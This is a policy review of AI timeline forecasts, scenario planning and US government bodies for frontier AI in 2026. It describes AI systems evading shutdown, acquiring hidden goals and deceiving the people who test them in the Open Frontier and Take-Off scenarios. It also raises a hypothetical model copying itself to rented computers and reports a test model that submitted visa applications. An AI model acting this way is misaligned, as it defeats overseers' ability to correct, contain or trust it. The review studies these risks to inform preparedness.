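The original table also lists the state of each domain in early 2026, and some of this is already out of date. It puts models well below expert level on FrontierMath, but within months GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. A government that used the table would have to update it several times a year.

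The review does recommend explicit triggers for *reassessment*. For example, once AI largely automates more than 50% of AI research, planners should revisit any policy that assumes slow progress. Even this milder trigger needs a precise definition. In Anthropic's index for August, AI led 26% of the company's research work and did large parts of more than 90% of it. Anthropic was either about halfway to the trigger or far past it, depending on what "largely automates" means.

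The case for committing in advance starts from the same history. If milestones pass and policy stays the same, the milestones may have been unimportant, or people may have adjusted to each one and moved the threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, takes the second view. It imagines commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims, and argues that companies should now pause because AI has done or nearly done these things. Hindsight weakens this argument, since the thresholds were chosen with the knowledge that AI had crossed them, and nobody had agreed to them in 2020. But the temptation to move a threshold is real. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they know how large it is and what avoiding it would cost.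 Ministers who want growth, or fear falling behind another country, have similar incentives.

A government can bind itself to a procedure without fixing the response in advance. The newsletter Transformer describes one such proposal, a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate policies. Koessler and colleagues list steps short of a ban, including more thorough tests and a duty to notify a regulator who can veto the release. For example, a reading above 40 hours under any of METR's three scoring methods could oblige a named agency to order further tests within two weeks and publish a decision with its reasons within a month. GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered that procedure, though the agency could still have concluded, as METR did, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

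## Making policy when forecasts disagree

Even with a procedure for responding to measurements, a government still has to decide how much to prepare before it has them. Ministers would like a date to plan around, but forecasters' dates are decades apart.

### Dates from 2028 to 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April–May survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. To count as AGI, a system on sale must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with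 a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or about 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2057.

| Forecast | Event | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, in its scenario *AI 2040* | Superintelligence, if nobody intervenes | 2030 |
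| METR's simple model, as IFP reports it | AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Superforecasters in the survey | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts in the survey | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

The definitions explain part of the gap. Under the survey's definition, a single occupation that AI couldn't do could delay AGI for years after AI had taken over most office work. The same experts expect large effects sooner. On average they gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to agriculture's, and 11% that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. These add up to a 35% chance of something like transformative AI, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because it compares averages with medians, but a government that planned around the AGI date could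 prepare too late for transformative AI.

The experts were also cautious about the near future. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. Eight-hour tasks were about 2.4 doublings away, or 17 months at one doubling every seven months. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching that level by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, so both must have expected a sharp slowdown or put little trust in the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. This is a reason to move the late forecasts somewhat earlier, but errors in forecasting exam-style tests are weak evidence about when AI could replace a lawyer.

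*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters. All five had shortened their estimates of the time until AGI in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable. The review concludes that the forecasts neither confirm nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

### Why the average date is not a plan

Suppose half of a minister's advisers expect transformative AI in 2030 and the other half in 2050. The average is 2040, a year that none of them predicts. A government that prepares for 2040 will be ten years late if the first group is right and ten years early if the second is.

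Preparing too early would do much less harm than preparing too late. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. At $84 million a year, opening such a body in 2030 instead of 2040 would cost an extra $840 million. If there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2030, the early start is worthwhile as long as being ready would avert losses of more than $1.68 billion. If the chance is only 10%, the figure rises to $8.4 billion. Both sums are small compared with the damage a major AI-enabled attack could do. A minister who puts the chance at 50% and one who puts it at 10% could therefore vote for the same budget, provided both believe the body would prevent some of that damage.

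More evidence may not bring the forecasts together, because people disagree about what the measurements mean. This disagreement worsens the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which AI improves faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute studied this disagreement in a pilot survey, asking eight AI-forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical developments in automated AI research. IFP points to a real example from August 2026, when Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up.

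Many government preparations still begin with a prediction. Officials rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the worst combinations, an approach that *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls "predict-then-act". An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with COVID-19. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so it misses much of what forecasters disagree about.

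### Five futures for 2030

Scenario planners describe several futures and ask how a policy would fare in each. Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 to give every department a common starting point.

The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five important and highly uncertain factors: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They then compared the outcomes in pairs and discarded inconsistent combinations, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. They did not vote on likelihood, so it would be a mistake to give each of the five a 20% chance.

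For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption, making six uncertainties, and scored each from 1 to 5.

| Future | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
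| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier. A high score for security means AI does what its operators intend and misuse is less severe. The scale is relative to what might plausibly happen by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI is substantially better than today's.

A government that tracked only AI capability could not distinguish between the *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* scenarios, which have the same capability score. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028, a market correction hurts investment, and job losses stay mostly among junior staff in a few industries. *Open Frontier* is much more dangerous because freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best, attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then evade shutdown.

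*Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* also share a capability score, with AI able to do most of a remote worker's tasks. In *Augmented Growth*, people stay involved in most decisions and many new jobs appear, partly because computing power is scarce. In *Transformation Economy*, two American companies dominate, only half of the people AI replaces find new work, and much of the profit leaves Britain. In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system has acquired hidden goals in training, and its developers dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race.

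The office proposes three exercises. In *backcasting*, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In *stress-testing*, they test a policy against each future to find where it would fail. In the third, they add a *shock*, such as a safety check that fails because nobody can test a general system in all its uses. The health department has already adapted the scenarios, using only the three with higher capability because it took advanced AI as given. That makes sense for finding weak points in a health service, but it can't show which plans would waste money if progress slowed.

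The office admits that its scenarios have several limits. It gives them no probabilities, so officials can't use them to judge whether a policy that does well in four futures and badly in one is worth the risk. The scenarios also leave out any response by the British government, which lets officials test a policy without others already built in but makes each future look harder to change than it would be. They generally assume that better AI leads to wider use, though the office accepts that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption. None of the five scenarios combines the two, so a department worried about overspending on the transition would have to write a sixth. The office also warns policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, which has no agreed definition and might arrive well after the first transformative effects.

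### Robust choice and adaptive pathways

Under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even the range of outcomes, planners can look for a policy that does tolerably well in many futures instead of the best policy for one. One way is to compare *regrets*. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the policy that would have been best there. The following losses, in billions of dollars, are invented to illustrate the method.

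| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Build capacity to respond | 5 | 15 | 60 | 20 |
| Restrict AI now | 30 | 25 | 40 | 30 |

Building capacity is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but its largest regret is smaller than that of either other policy. This result does not depend on the chance of a take-off. Assuming the other two futures are equally likely, restricting AI now would have a lower expected loss than building capacity only if the chance of a take-off exceeded about 47%.

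This method doesn't require people to agree on the probabilities, but they can still disagree about the losses. Suppose that building capacity helps less in a take-off than the table assumes, so that the loss is 80 instead of 60. The largest regret for building capacity rises to 40, and restricting AI now becomes the robust choice. People who agree about the odds may therefore still disagree about AI policy, because they disagree about whether a well-prepared government could do anything useful in a take-off.

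*Adaptive pathways* extend the comparison to sequences of measures taken over time. Mengesha and colleagues name Dutch flood protection among the fields that monitor and adapt instead of relying on one forecast. A planner who doesn't know how far the sea will rise this century can build a dike with a base wide enough for it to be raised later, and keep the land behind it free of houses. This first step is valuable partly because it keeps later measures possible. The planner works out how much sea-level rise each measure can withstand and how long the next one takes to build, then uses a *signpost*, such as the measured rate of rise, to decide when to start the next measure.

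For AI, useful signposts would distinguish between futures that call for different policies. One good candidate is the lag between the best closed models and freely downloadable ones. The Government Office for Science puts it at around three months today, and its scenarios have it narrowing in *Open Frontier* and growing to about 18 months in *Transformation Economy*. Another candidate is the delay between a company's first internal use of a model and its public release, which would lengthen on the way to *Take-Off*. Automated research is harder to track because, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the available information depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

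Governments also have less time to respond if they notice AI progress late. A Dutch planner who notices faster sea-level rise a year late can probably still raise the dike in time. In *Take-Off*, officials who noticed a year late might not act until the leading system had gained control of critical infrastructure.

### Asking what a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that lets planners prepare without deciding which forecast is right. Planners start with a hypothetical crisis, such as a company's unreleased model copying itself to rented computers. Someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the cloud provider shut the copy down. A government can check today whether it has these abilities, without knowing whether the crisis will come in 2028, 2045 or never. Armed forces and disaster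 agencies already plan this way.

The method has three steps:

1. Collect varied scenarios. The researchers use four classes of threat: power concentration, loss of control, and biological and cyber attacks using AI. In each class they look for eight scenarios, one for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm.
2. Rate each government capability against each scenario. A capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters decide whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
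3. Choose a decision rule and rank the capabilities. A "no-regret" rule favours those that often help without serious side effects, while an insurance rule favours those that are irreplaceable in the worst cases.

Varied scenarios matter because a list dominated by one threat skews preparations toward it. Of the 15 scenarios used to develop an American list of emergency capabilities, 12 involved terrorism, which drew attention away from other threats.

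In a pilot, coordination between institutions and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost every ranking rule. If that result held up, ministers could start on both before agreeing how much risk to accept. Existing services seemed partly able to handle biological and cyber attacks, but much less able to handle a loss of control over AI. In a single loss-of-control scenario, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities rated could be irreplaceable, so a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail.

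The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities. The research team did the rating, and no capability received more than two ratings, so the rankings mainly show what the method could produce. The choice of scenarios also favours preparing for disaster. When two scenarios fitted the same slot, the researchers kept the more severe one. Most of the chosen scenarios fit *Take-Off* better than *Slow Burn*, though each fits at least two of the British futures. Every scenario is a crisis, so even the "no-regret" rule leaves out what a capability would cost if no crisis occurred.

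### Low-regret measures and preserved options

A low-regret measure has to be worth its cost in calm worlds too. IFP's 23 recommendations respond to a letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They propose preparing for it with measures that meet five criteria. Each should:

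- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes a danger;
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage; and
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

| Area | Number of measures | Example | Value if research is never automated |
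|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Laws on incident reports and whistleblowers | Good, since other AI risks remain |
| State capacity | 3 | A larger CAISI | Good, for the same reason |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for very rapid progress | Low, but so is the cost |
| Verification | 6 | A data centre that outsiders can fully inspect | Low unless states want an agreement for other reasons |
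| Resilience | 2 | Better cyber and biological defences | High, since human attackers and natural diseases exist anyway |
| American lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment | Disputed |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China | Moderate |

The judgements in the last column are not IFP's. They suggest that "low-regret" covers recommendations with quite different risks. Better defences against disease would be worth paying for even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Export controls reduce chip-makers' sales and might make China less willing to agree on anything, so someone who fears a race more than a Chinese lead could regret them a lot.

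In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), apply similar reasoning with far fewer limits on spending. They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for that oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. This means better information from companies, protection for whistleblowers, more testing, stronger security against theft, and hiring more experts than present laws require.

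Some researchers want definitions that an agency can update, and cite a California bill as a warning. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model it was built on. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) likewise argues that governments should set up systems for making and applying rules, including registers of frontier models and AI agents.

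The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to keeping their options open. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, the stakes are so high that the remaining 5% would justify it many times over. This argument works only if the measure is also very unlikely to do harm, because a 5% chance of making the transition worse would cancel an equal chance of improving it. It also can't help a minister choose between two useful measures that need the same scarce experts.

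### One policy in all five futures

To see how much these methods can settle, suppose Britain, or a similar country without a leading AI company, is deciding whether to spend the equivalent of $84 million a year on a state body that evaluates AI models.

| Future | What the body could do | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Advise hospitals and courts on which systems are reliable, and watch for a breakthrough that ends the slowdown | Pressure to cut its budget after the 2028 market correction |
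| Open Frontier | Test downloadable models without needing anyone's permission, and warn banks and power companies about new attacks | It can't recall a model that people have already copied |
| Augmented Growth | Supply tests for shared international standards | Other countries may comply only on paper |
| Transformation Economy | Examine the two dominant American systems before public services depend on them | The companies could refuse access, and testing does nothing for people who have lost their jobs |
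| Take-Off | Search the leading system for hidden goals | Close allies get access months late, and the system deceives the people who test it |

In *Slow Burn*, the body would cost $336 million over the four years to 2030 and might find nothing alarming. Some of that money would still improve decisions about ordinary AI, and a few skilled staff would be in place if progress resumed. The body would probably be most useful in *Open Frontier* and *Augmented Growth*, where it could obtain the models and others could act on its findings.

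In the *Take-Off* scenario, an official testing body could do harm, because ministers would have a better excuse to connect a deceptive system to power grids and payment systems if it had passed the tests. A body designed for this scenario would have to be free to report that it can't tell whether a system is safe, and someone in government would have to treat that answer as a reason to wait.

The other weakness is access. IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies and to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. The United States could require access to the companies by law, but a government without a leading AI company would have to negotiate for it, ideally before the companies or the White House became reluctant to share. The same $84 million could therefore buy much more for the United States than for Britain. The stress test gives Britain a reason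 to negotiate access before hiring more staff. It can't show whether $84 million is the right amount, because that depends on probabilities the scenarios leave out.

### Too weak for a take-off, or too much without one

Someone who expects a fast take-off can object that low-regret measures are the wrong ones to choose. The criteria favour policies that help in many futures, so they tend to miss those that matter only in the worst ones. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues provides weak evidence for this. When they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, getting institutions to work together qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model ranked first, at 32%. The ranking was very different under most of the other counting rules.

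Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They think substantive regulation could then become necessary and politically inevitable, and they want regulators to have flexible powers before that point. But the specific measures they recommend give agencies little power to restrict what companies do. If stopping a dangerous project required a new law, automated research could advance faster than the legislature could act, and even an agency that understood the danger would have no power to stop it.

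They also leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, because a government could use them against its critics or to entrench itself. They cite the American defence department's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be punishing the company for its position in a contract negotiation. A government might need the same powers in a real emergency. Legislators could partly resolve this by passing a narrow conditional law in advance, with a trigger they choose while calm and a power that expires unless they renew it. Winter and Bullock support conditional rules in general. Such a law would do little harm in *Slow Burn*, but it would still depend on someone measuring the trigger correctly.

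Mengesha and colleagues suggest another partial answer. In their pilot, existential scenarios required only a few capabilities that less severe catastrophes did not, all for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. If fuller ratings confirm this, a government could make the broadly useful measures its main programme and add the containment capabilities as insurance.

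The opposite objection is that preparing for extremes wastes money and attracts bad regulation. The waste is modest for a testing body, but it could be large under the almost unlimited budget that Winter and Bullock propose. Money may also matter less than people. IFP has recommended 184 staff for CAISI, and some would probably come from the small group already working on safety at AI companies, where they might be more useful.

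The worry about regulation is harder to dismiss, because an agency with new staff and powers has a reason to find uses for them. Winter and Bullock can't guarantee that nobody will abuse those powers. They rely on oversight by elected politicians, and note that most of their proposals involve gathering information without restricting anyone. IFP adds that a government without a plan may do worse under pressure, for example by banning new data centres after a frightening incident, which would also block beneficial uses of AI. Nobody has measured whether this danger is greater than the danger of an agency misusing its powers. A government can reduce the risk of misuse by giving the agency broad powers to gather information and narrow powers to impose restrictions, but someone who expects a take-off would consider that arrangement too weak.

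## What the United States has set up

The United States has done more to gather information about advanced AI than to give anyone power over it. By December 2026 the Pentagon was legally required to plan for AGI, the National Security Agency (NSA) had orders to set a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, and six companies had promised the president they would submit to audits. No general federal law requires developers to have their models tested before release. The binding rules on frontier developers come from states such as California and New York.

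### A Pentagon committee on AGI

Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The section gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, co-chair the committee.

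The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service and of the National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. The secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department and from defence innovation centres. These members control budgets and forces, so they could carry out much of what they recommend, but no other department has a guaranteed seat.

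The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the committee six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI.
2. Forecast the development of technologies that could lead to AGI, from frontier models to brain-inspired computing.
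3. Assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Analyse how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect operations and future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for using and overseeing such AI, with limits that preserve human decision-making, a way for people to override it, and measurable goals.
6. Study the threat from adversaries' AI and develop ways to counter it.

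The committee must meet at least once every three months. By 31 January 2027 the deputy secretary must report its findings to the congressional defence committees and publish all of the report except a classified annex. If the Pentagon set the committee up on time, the committee must meet at least three times before then. It is unclear whether it has met. The law does not require it to announce meetings or publish minutes, so the January report may be the first public account of its work.

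The section expires on 31 December 2027. Unless Congress renews it, the committee will lose its legal basis before the earliest AGI date in the forecast table above.

The act does not define AGI, though an earlier bill with the same deadlines did. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The bill defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". It listed five duties and set no meeting schedule. The act added the provisions on human override and the duty to write a policy for systems more advanced than today's, but dropped Rounds's suggestions for financing AGI through purchase commitments and loan guarantees.

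The missing definition matters little for planning, because the committee's first duty covers anything more advanced than existing AI. The committee can start without deciding whether GPT-6 Astra is already AGI. A definition matters more if the Pentagon wants part of its policy to take effect only when AGI arrives. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, written before the act passed, used IBM's definition, which requires AI to match people at any task. A system that could do everything except compose music well would not meet that definition, but it would meet Rounds's.

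### The voluntary review of frontier models

The White House set its general direction in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race". In its opening statement, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. This resembles the state-led race described earlier, except that the competitors are private companies. The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies but gives them no new legal powers. In January 2026, a House subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, about the plan. The hearing was meant to inform future legislation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

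Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made officials more worried about cyberattacks because it can find software flaws. For the same reason, the company gave it only to selected partners in April. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI in May but postponed it, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. The draft had asked companies for 90 days of access to advanced models before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June asked for no more than 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

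The text of the order, number 14409, is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review has five steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
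4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies and banks can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release, so defenders may have more than a month to fix the problems found in testing.

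This order is the closest thing the federal government has to a trigger for action. It has an indicator, a threshold and a named official who decides when a model has crossed it, but the action that follows is optional. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Its threshold is also based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could automate AI research or teach a novice to make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

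A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing shortly afterwards, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies outside the briefing could therefore have to decide whether to join without reading the terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the terms in September.

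There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but hiding the threshold is harder to defend. If the NSA raised the threshold every time a popular model came close, nobody outside the government and the companies would know.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. Attackers could also target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models.

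According to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the government can sometimes make a company suspend a model, even though the review is voluntary. That power is not tied to any published threshold, so companies don't know what would lead to a suspension and can't prepare for one.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff. Some of the agencies that evaluate these models are therefore also among their most eager users. This gives them practical experience with the models, but perhaps also less reason to recommend a delay.

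### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the civilian body that tests AI models and develops ways of measuring them. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in 2025. It depends on companies' cooperation. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier developer.

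CAISI cannot require access to a model or block its release. Order 14409 also gives it a secondary role, because the NSA's director sets the cyber threshold and NIST is one of several bodies that advise. The NSA is probably better at judging cyber capabilities, since it knows how real attacks work. But a threshold for automated AI research would need testers who understand machine-learning research and can publish enough for outsiders to check their work. CAISI seems better suited to that, which is one argument for the larger budget and staff that IFP recommends.

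### An accord with six companies

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The one-page document commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The layers include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

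Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but as Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) explains, it creates no legally binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

The order renaming AI "super intelligence", or "SI", was issued the same day and applies to official communications where the law allows. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the order was justified on the grounds that the old term no longer reflects what the technology can do. The new name sets no threshold and gives no agency a new duty. It may make planning harder, because an official report on "SI risks" could now be about errors in a chatbot's tax advice, and agencies that want to plan for AI far more capable than the best humans need another term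 for it.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that signed the AI accord and set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cites a White House statement for the dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
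| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The auditors could start work a month before the standards are due. The board committees may have little to review at first, because their target date is also the deadline for the standards. The standards are also internal, so one company could pass an audit with controls that another would consider inadequate. Audits would give a government much better evidence if all six companies had to meet the same standard and the government could read the results.

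### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force at that meeting was the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research and engineering. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), published in Fortune.

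Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to the Hindustan Times. The venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

Under its charter, the group is to study AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, among other things. Its report should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. The group is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the group will leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risk, according to the Hindustan Times' *US intelligence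 chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. That period ends on 12 February 2027, though the charter allows the group to continue or to pass its functions to an agency. If METR's recent trend holds, the length of software tasks that AI can complete will roughly double during those 120 days.

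Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, which draws on reports by Semafor and Bloomberg, describes how the group has divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system through which laboratories give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The Force is also commissioning a risk report from the president's science advisers on three subjects:

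- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and
- "model control and accountability".

The third subject is the most relevant to loss of control. Sacks co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and also takes part in the Force, so the risk report may be less independent than an outside review.

The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but that week the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force has not published any penalty for late reports.

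The new bodies and arrangements differ in what they measure and what they can do about it.

| Body or arrangement | Indicator | Power to act | Plan for the period after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Forecasts of progress towards AGI, with no set value | Advises, though its members can act within the Pentagon | Military use and foreign threats only |
| NSA, under order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark with a threshold | Decides which models are covered, but cannot use the order to demand access | None in the order |
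| CAISI | Tests of models that companies provide | Reports what it finds | Not part of its testing role |
| The accord | Each company's own controls and audits | Company boards can act; the government has no penalty under the accord | None announced |
| Super Intelligence Force | None announced | Recommends measures and coordinates agencies | None announced |

### The case against slowing down

The administration's main argument against slowing down is competition with China. MeriTalk reported that Kupor told CNBC there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries from advancing if America paused. Clayton adds that being first would make the United States better able to deal with the risks, including those from adversaries. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), a CNN report, notes that Trump ranks staying ahead of China and protecting the economic gains from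 AI above growing public concern.

Kupor is right that an American pause would not bind anyone else. It could still slow China somewhat, since rivals copy American advances. The two governments have also agreed to a dialogue on AI. The administration hasn't specified how long a lead it needs or how it would use that lead to reduce the risks.

The second argument is that existing law is enough. Clayton said in an interview, described in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, together with the Justice Department and other agencies, can deal with harm from AI. This is persuasive for ordinary harm, such as a faulty medical chatbot, where a victim can sue and a company can pay, but much weaker for a catastrophe. A court can order compensation after a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, but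 it can't reverse the damage, which could far exceed what any company owns.

Clayton also compares AI with aviation and finance, where government promoted both the industry and its safety. He expects rules for AI to emerge from dialogue with companies, as he says they did in other industries. But US airlines can't fly passengers in an aircraft the government hasn't certified, and the law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts. Both examples support compulsory standards more than a voluntary accord.

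The case for starting with promises is stronger. The government and the companies set dates for audits just over two months after signing the accord, while a statute could take years. A voluntary scheme is also easier to correct if the first audits measure the wrong things. Kupor doesn't want to rely on companies' word alone. He has suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials check compliance and enforce it where necessary. A public promise might also have some legal force, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers.

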